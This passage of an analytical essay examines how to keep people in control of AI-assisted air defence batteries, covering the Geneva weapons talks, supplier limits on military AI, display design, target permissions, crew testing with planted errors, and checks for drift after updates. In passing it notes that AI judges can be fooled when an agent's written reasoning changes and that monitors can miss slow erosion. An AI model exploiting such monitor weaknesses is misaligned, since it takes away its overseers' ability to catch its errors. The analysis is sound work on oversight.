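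Britain's standard is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence adopted it in a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and explained that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Like the American standard, it permits a close-in gun to fire automatically but doesn't specify how long a captain may leave the gun on. The main legal difference is that Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so its weapons reviews are a treaty obligation as well as a policy.

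### The Geneva text of September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument at their final session, which ended on the night of 4 September. A transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes In den Bosch's summary of the elements. They describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the law of war applies, require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance, and include measures on risk and accountability.

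The description covers more than its title suggests. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. By that test, a battery with an automatic mode seems to count even if its crew always approves each shot. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. The 2025 draft also does not exclude a weapon just because it is used only against objects, but it allows for certain types of system to be excluded later, and air defences are an obvious candidate.

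Human Rights Watch reports that several states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The table lists what was removed and the likely consequences for an air defence battery.

| Removed | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| References to design and development | Less pressure on the companies and officials who decide how the software works |
| References to international law beyond the law of war | Less basis for invoking human rights law |
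| Ethical considerations | A lawful system faces no further question about whether people should use it |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No explicit basis for demanding that a classifier give reasons for its labels |

The last deletion matters most for air defence, because an operator can't easily question a label that comes without reasons. Despite the deletion, according to In den Bosch, people must still be able to understand how such weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

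The word order also changed from "human judgement and control" in the draft to "control and human judgment" in the final text, so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended applying "human" to both terms. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the new version because it considered the text clear that people exercise the control. If Greece is right, the change does little harm.

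Türkiye was ready to accept the report on its stated understanding that the references to control create no new legal standard, do not require constant direct control, and allow weapons to act within mission parameters that a person has authorised, including for self-protection. This comes close to describing advance authorisation. Other governments need not share this interpretation, but it shows how much automatic air defence the agreed wording can allow.

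### Should the rules bind?

The review conference that ended on 21 November had to decide what to do with this text. According to Jurist, a legal news service, it gave the experts a mandate to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

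Support for such rules had grown during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. By the end of the September session, the total was 76 states, including 70 parties, a majority of the convention's members. In November the coalition counted 98 states, but that total included states merely open to a binding instrument. Under the consensus rule, a majority could not overcome American and Russian opposition. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that this opposition had already led diplomats to doubt the outcome in September.

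Austria, one of seven states that led the push for a treaty, argues that without common rules each government will interpret the law in its own way. It also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the experts' text at the last minute, and warned that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Russia replies that existing law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons may reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Britain and China each welcomed the September report and called for a new mandate that could win broad agreement.

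Russia is right that deliberately shooting down an airliner is already illegal. But if each state decides for itself what control requires, other states have little basis for objecting when a battery stays in automatic mode for a week beside a civil air corridor. A treaty could limit how long a battery may stay in that mode, or require somebody to watch the corridor. A better objection to such a treaty is that nobody could verify compliance, because a crew can change a battery's mode in seconds and inspectors could not tell afterwards which mode it had used. Compliance with much of the law of war can't be verified either, yet that law still shapes training and weapons reviews. The difficulty of verification therefore doesn't rule out having rules, but it is a reason to prefer ones that leave evidence, such as mandatory records of operating modes.

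### What a company's contract can secure

Suppliers can also set limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its language model, Claude. One was on mass surveillance of Americans and the other was on fully autonomous weapons, by which Anthropic meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but did not rule them out for the future. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and held that the law and the government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. After the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

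The restriction would have affected air defence less than its name suggests. A battery in automatic mode with a person supervising it ("on the loop") might not have counted as fully autonomous. The restriction would also have allowed a system to summarise track 207 for an operator who then decided whether to fire.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards. The published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement fixes those standards as they stood at signing, so a later, weaker directive would not loosen the limit. But the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each engagement, and it exempts many supervised defences from senior review. The limit therefore adds little where department policy already allows automatic fire.

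OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This safeguard is weaker for an air defence battery than for a drone that has lost its radio link, because the battery stays in one place and may have a good network connection.

A contract can define forbidden uses, require notice before a model changes, and let the supplier withdraw. Enforcing these terms is harder, because the supplier may not see what happens on a classified network and a lawsuit comes long after a weapon is fired. NSPM-11 further restricts suppliers by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's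 policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Part of this is justified because if a supplier could switch off a battery's software during a raid, a contractual dispute could get people killed. The rule against unapproved changes could also protect operators from a new model that makes unfamiliar mistakes. It is unclear whether the memorandum permits a model trained to refuse certain targeting requests. If the government knew about the refusals when it bought the model, the supplier could argue that it had approved them. An official could answer that a refusal still prevents use.

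Even an enforceable limit applies only to the supplier that negotiated it. The manufacturer of an air defence battery could buy a model from a competitor, or use one that anyone can download and no company can withdraw.

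## Which designs and procedures keep a person in control?

Whether an operator gets another 20 seconds or a second source of evidence depends on the people who design the battery, write its procedures, train its crew and approve its updates. A supplier's contract can forbid a use of its model, but it can't provide that time or evidence. Little public evidence comes from trials with working air defence crews, so the case for most safeguards rests on accidents, experiments on students and guidance for testers.

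### From a principle to a requirement

Engineers can't build "meaningful human control" until somebody turns it into requirements that a system can fail. A NATO research group, HFM-330, worked on this for four years. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, build on its work and on six dimensions of control from an earlier NATO team:

- freedom to choose among the possible actions
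- the ability to change the system's behaviour, either live or by setting limits beforehand
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do

The group drafted example requirements for each dimension but left the thresholds blank. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to supply the figure and a test. For a battery defending a port, a measurable requirement might be that in 95% of test engagements with possible aircraft, the operator has at least 20 seconds between seeing a recommendation and the last moment she can stop the shot.

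Boardman and McNeish spread human control over a system's whole life, from law and policy through design, testing, training and mission planning to the mission and a debrief. They accept that people may have to set limits for point defence in advance, which makes the earlier stages matter more. Reviews should continue once the system is in service, particularly after somebody retrains a model or moves the system to a new environment. The framework is a good checklist, but it doesn't show that any particular safeguard works.

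### Evidence the operator can check

Operators can catch invented and outdated statements more easily if each sentence of a summary links to its source and shows the source's age. In the summary of track 207, the unidentified object approaching the port, "RL31 was on the ground" would be labelled "airfield chat, 9 minutes old", and selecting the label would open the original message. A second AI-written explanation would be a poor substitute for these links. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post from a British AI security programme, warns that such explanations can hide faulty logic.

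The display should separate observations from the software's inferences. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that mixes the two in the picture of the battle it carries from one watch to the next, so the relieving officer can't tell them apart.

Links do not show what a summary leaves out, but ordinary software could do so by displaying a fixed list of expected sources with a result for each, such as "flight plans: one match" or "airspace orders: search failed". Opening all seven sources on track 207 at five seconds each would take 35 seconds, so only a crew with minutes to spare could do it.

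The experiments partly support this approach. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, using software advice that was right 75% of the time. The students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload when the display explained how the software had compared the vehicles. A label saying that the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall benefit. Students rejected more low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

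Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite another team's study in which this happened, and two of their own earlier experiments in which explanations mainly helped people accept correct advice. A literature review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes a study in which people got better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Designers therefore need to test each display with wrong advice before they count it as a safeguard.

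Another option is to withhold the recommendation until the operator has examined the evidence. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people examined extra information more closely when they had no recommendation. But they also decided more slowly and less accurately without one, so this design could have the same drawbacks.

An operator also needs evidence that does not come through the model, such as a camera picture, an IFF reply or a call to air traffic control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such evidence to make them doubt the missile symbol.

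A second source helps more when its errors are less related to those of the first. Suppose a classifier labels 1% of harmless aircraft hostile, and a second source wrongly supports that label 10% of the time. If the errors are unrelated, requiring both sources to agree cuts wrong labels from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If the second source always repeats half of the classifier's errors and supports the other half 10% of the time, the rate falls only to about 1 in 180.

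A second language model is a doubtful check on the first. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on the same one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason. They also cite research in which changing an AI agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased the false-positive rates of the AI judges assessing it by up to 90%.

Requiring agreement also means missing some threats. If a camera confirms 95% of real threats, the crew is not allowed to fire at the other 5%, and in thick cloud it may not be allowed to fire at all. That restriction is reasonable when the track may be an airliner, but usually too strict when it is an incoming missile.

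### Limits on what the software may do

Separate permissions for different types of target stop a rule that suits missiles from being applied to aircraft. They can also state what happens if nobody answers in time, so that nobody discovers during a raid that silence means "fire". An illustrative set might be:

| Type of track | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile or rocket | A commander, in advance and for a limited period | Fire |
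| Small drone, airspace closed | A commander, in advance, with an operator able to object | Fire |
| Small drone, airspace open | An operator, for each shot | Hold |
| Possibly crewed aircraft | An operator, for each shot, with two independent sources | Hold |

The joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC gives some support for the division. It suggests that even a strict demand for human reasoning about every use of force might allow an exception for missiles, rockets and drones, but not for aircraft, which may have people inside. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers a way to approve such permissions separately. Under its "task-based certification", testers approve a system for one task at a time and withhold approval where the evidence is too weak. A battery could qualify for automatic fire at rockets years before it qualified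 for drones. The guidebook acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time and money to build, and that judging performance can be subjective.

The main weakness is that software assigns the type. In 2003, Patriot labelled an F/A-18 a ballistic missile and shot it down, and that label would put the aircraft in the most permissive row of the table. Permission should also depend on measurements that are hard to confuse, such as a ballistic missile's speed and trajectory, and a track that fits two rows should get the stricter rule. Under that rule, the system would need approval to fire at a cruise missile that flies like an aircraft, and approval might come too late.

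Engineers can enforce these limits outside the model. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks a model's output when it becomes a command to another system. If a language model issued a command to relabel track 207 as "hostile", the software could block the change until an operator confirmed it. The check adds little delay, but it can enforce only rules that somebody has written precisely.

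The default matters even if operators nearly always answer. Suppose software labels 200 real threats and 100 harmless aircraft hostile, and operators miss the deadline for 5% of each group. If silence means "hold", about ten threats go unengaged. If silence means "fire", the battery shoots at about five harmless aircraft. Reasoning like this, rather than a trial, supports setting defaults by type. Oktenli argues in a related Modern War Institute article that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule for regaining lost permissions than a weapon loitering near civilians.

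A limit on simultaneous approvals is meant to prevent rubber-stamping. In the earlier example of 20 drones, one operator has time to check only eight properly. The software could stop adding tracks to her queue at eight and send the rest to colleagues, so checking all 20 would take three operators. If she is alone, either the other 12 drones are not engaged or a commander authorises automatic fire at them. This is still more honest than having her approve all 20 at eight seconds each, because the commander has knowingly accepted the risk.

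Richard and colleagues cite studies in which people supervised vehicles and robots less well when they had several to watch under time pressure. The time available to intervene was one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience. These studies do not establish how many things an air defence operator can safely watch at once, so each armed force would have to find its own limit by testing.

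### Training crews to disagree

Crews that see only correct recommendations in drills have no practice at rejecting wrong ones. Instructors can mix in wrong labels, then show the crew which labels were wrong and what evidence would have exposed them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists training on known-wrong cases as a condition for effective oversight. A crew will also learn to approve recommendations if it is scored on how many targets it engages per hour. Where managers measure how much work people get through, the paper adds the condition that overriding the software must not harm anyone's career.

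This advice is sensible, but it is not experimental evidence that the training works. The training takes simulator time and instructors, and it could make crews too suspicious. If half of the recommendations in an exercise are wrong, crews may be just as distrustful in a raid where nearly all are right. Instructors should therefore vary the proportion of wrong recommendations and penalise unnecessary rejections as well as missed errors.

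### A test with 100 recommendations

Testers can also measure control by planting errors. When a person is in the loop, the Department of Defense's guidebook recommends testing whether the interface supports informed decisions. When a person is on the loop, it recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and raises alerts, and whether the person responds effectively. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, includes users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in the evaluation.

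One case in the guidebook supports studying people and software together. Before the flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, experts analysed how the person and the software could together produce unsafe commands. The mandatory safety processes were already complete, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between the person and the software turned out to be ambiguous.

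Neither document covers a language model that only advises an air defence crew. The manual excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, and the guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act.

Suppose testers give each crew 100 recommendations to fire, 10 of them wrong, under realistic deadlines. A rejection counts only if it comes in time to stop the shot. One crew checks the evidence and rejects 9 of the wrong recommendations and 2 of the right ones. A second approves all 100. The table also includes the average results of a third crew that rejects 11 at random.

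| Crew | Approved | Harmless tracks approved | Real threats rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the evidence | 89 | 1 | 2 | 97 |
| Approves everything | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects 11 at random | 89 | About 9 | About 10 | About 81 |

A crew that checks each recommendation can have the same approval rate as one that guesses, even though the first catches nearly every error and the second hardly any. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that a crew is approving recommendations without checking them. If a system update left only one wrong recommendation in 100, a perfect crew would approve the other 99.

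The share of correct decisions can also mislead. The first crew caught 9 of 10 wrong recommendations (90%) and rejected 2 of 90 right ones (2.2%). If only one recommendation in 100 were wrong, a crew with the same rates would be right about 97.7% of the time, while a crew that approved everything would be right 99% of the time. Testers therefore need to measure separately how often a crew catches wrong recommendations and how often it rejects right ones.

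The first crew's checks were well worth making for possible airliners but harmful for small drones. Compared with approving everything, the crew prevented nine wrong shots and let two threats through. With the earlier figures for a possible airliner (150 deaths from a wrong shot, 30 from a missed threat), the checks saved 1,350 lives and led to 60 deaths. With the figures for a small drone (losses of 1 and 10), they avoided a loss of 9 and caused a loss of 20.

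*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding goal called synergy, in which people and AI together perform better than either would alone. The first crew made 97 correct decisions, compared with the software's 90. To establish synergy, testers would also have to measure how well the crew performs without recommendations.

Ten wrong cases give only a rough estimate of a crew's ability. Catching nine is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100% (a 95% confidence interval), and a crew that really catches 70% would catch at least nine about 15% of the time. Ten cases are therefore too few to show that a crew meets a 90% standard. They are enough to distinguish a crew that catches nine from one that approves everything, because catching none is consistent with a true rate of at most about 31%.

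If a crew caught 90 of 100 wrong recommendations, the range would narrow to between 82% and 95%. With the same proportion of errors, that test would need 1,000 recommendations and take more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. Testers could instead pool the results of ten crews, but the average might hide a weak crew. They could also plant more errors per session, but crews would then be warier than on an ordinary watch.

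### Records that let an inquiry reconstruct the decision

If a command post used a language model, investigators would need more than the radar data and button presses that the Vincennes recorded. A useful record would also include the model version, the sources the model searched, the exact summary shown on the screen, the links the operator opened, the permission in force, and the time and content of every decision.

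Such a record should include rejections. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approval becomes routine, so they want forces to count rejections and document the reasons. Operators could choose a reason from a short list after the engagement, so that recording it would not delay their decisions.

Richard and colleagues also describe a way to rerun a decision. Software saves every exchange between the model and other systems, and investigators later replay the case with the saved responses in place of live ones. They can then remove one item, such as the relief flight's plan, and see whether the summary changes. The replay covers only what the software recorded, and a log of which documents the model used is not enough to identify which one caused the mistake.

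Records don't prevent the shot that they later help investigate, and they require storage, engineering work and protection against theft. They may also lead operators to choose whichever decision is easier to defend afterwards. For example, a force that investigates mistaken shots but not missed threats would encourage its crews to hold fire.

### Keeping control through upgrades

Richard and colleagues list ten narrow claims about AI agents that tests might be able to support, in three groups:

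- **What the system may do.** It has a bounded mission, testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen.
- **Whether it stays the same.** Testers can distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, find its cause, and correct it everywhere in time.
- **How its parts work together.** Tests cover the assembled system and the messages between its agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect unexpected behaviour.

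They do not assess whether a person can supervise the system, which they call the largest gap. Assessing this requires experiments on people and a stable system to compare their performance against. Many of the methods they propose come from preprints, and nobody has validated them under military conditions.

Under one proposal for detecting gradual erosion, the force keeps a frozen copy of the system as originally approved and regularly runs it on a sample of live inputs to see how far the system in service has changed from the approved version. Monitoring software that keeps updating its definition of normal can miss a slow decline, because each small change becomes part of the baseline.

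Approval rules can have the same flaw. Suppose an update passes if the share of errors that crews catch falls by no more than 3 percentage points from the previous version. Five updates that each lowered the share by 3 points would all pass, though together they would take it from 80% to 65%. If the rule also forbade a fall of more than 5 points from the original version, the second update would fail, because it would bring the share down to 74%. The original should not be the only standard, however, since it may do badly against drones that did not exist when officials approved it.

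A frozen copy shows how the software has changed, but not whether the crew's ability to catch its mistakes has changed. Measuring that requires repeated tests with crews, which are expensive. Detecting a fall from 80% to 72% in the share of errors caught would take about 440 planted errors for each version, or 44 sessions of the 100-recommendation test. A force could reserve tests of that size for changes to the model, the operating mode or the number of batteries per operator, and run smaller tests after minor corrections.

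The Department of Defense's manual requires independent test data that developers never see, so that they can't tune a model to pass. The guidebook recommends rerunning failure cases after each code change. Testers could then check every new Patriot version against a case such as a descending jet with a dead transponder.

Expiry dates deal with changes that nobody has noticed or declared, such as those that come from an agent's memory. Richard and colleagues propose that evidence should expire under defined conditions and that somebody should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Permission for automatic fire might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the model, the location or the staffing changed. They also mention plans that approve a limited range of modifications in advance, so that minor corrections would not need a full review.

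If 40 batteries each needed a two-day test every 90 days, the force would lose about 320 battery-days a year, nearly the same as losing one battery for the whole year. A permission that lapsed during a raid could also get people killed. Permissions should therefore expire only after ample warning, and the battery should then return to having a person approve each shot. A named commander should be able to grant a short, recorded extension.

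If an update still causes problems, the crew needs to be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The Department of Defense's manual tells test organisations to support this. Keeping the old version installed makes the switch faster, but that version may lack a security fix or fail to recognise a newer drone, and the crew may be out of practice with it.

An agent's memory makes it harder to return to an earlier software version. If the new version wrongly concluded that a relief corridor had closed, and stored that conclusion where other agents could copy it, reinstalling the old software would not remove the mistake. Richard and colleagues note that current systems struggle to correct every copy, and that restoring an earlier snapshot of the memory also discards valid information gained since. During a raid, it may be quicker to keep the new version and require a person's approval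 for each shot until the crew can safely take the battery offline.
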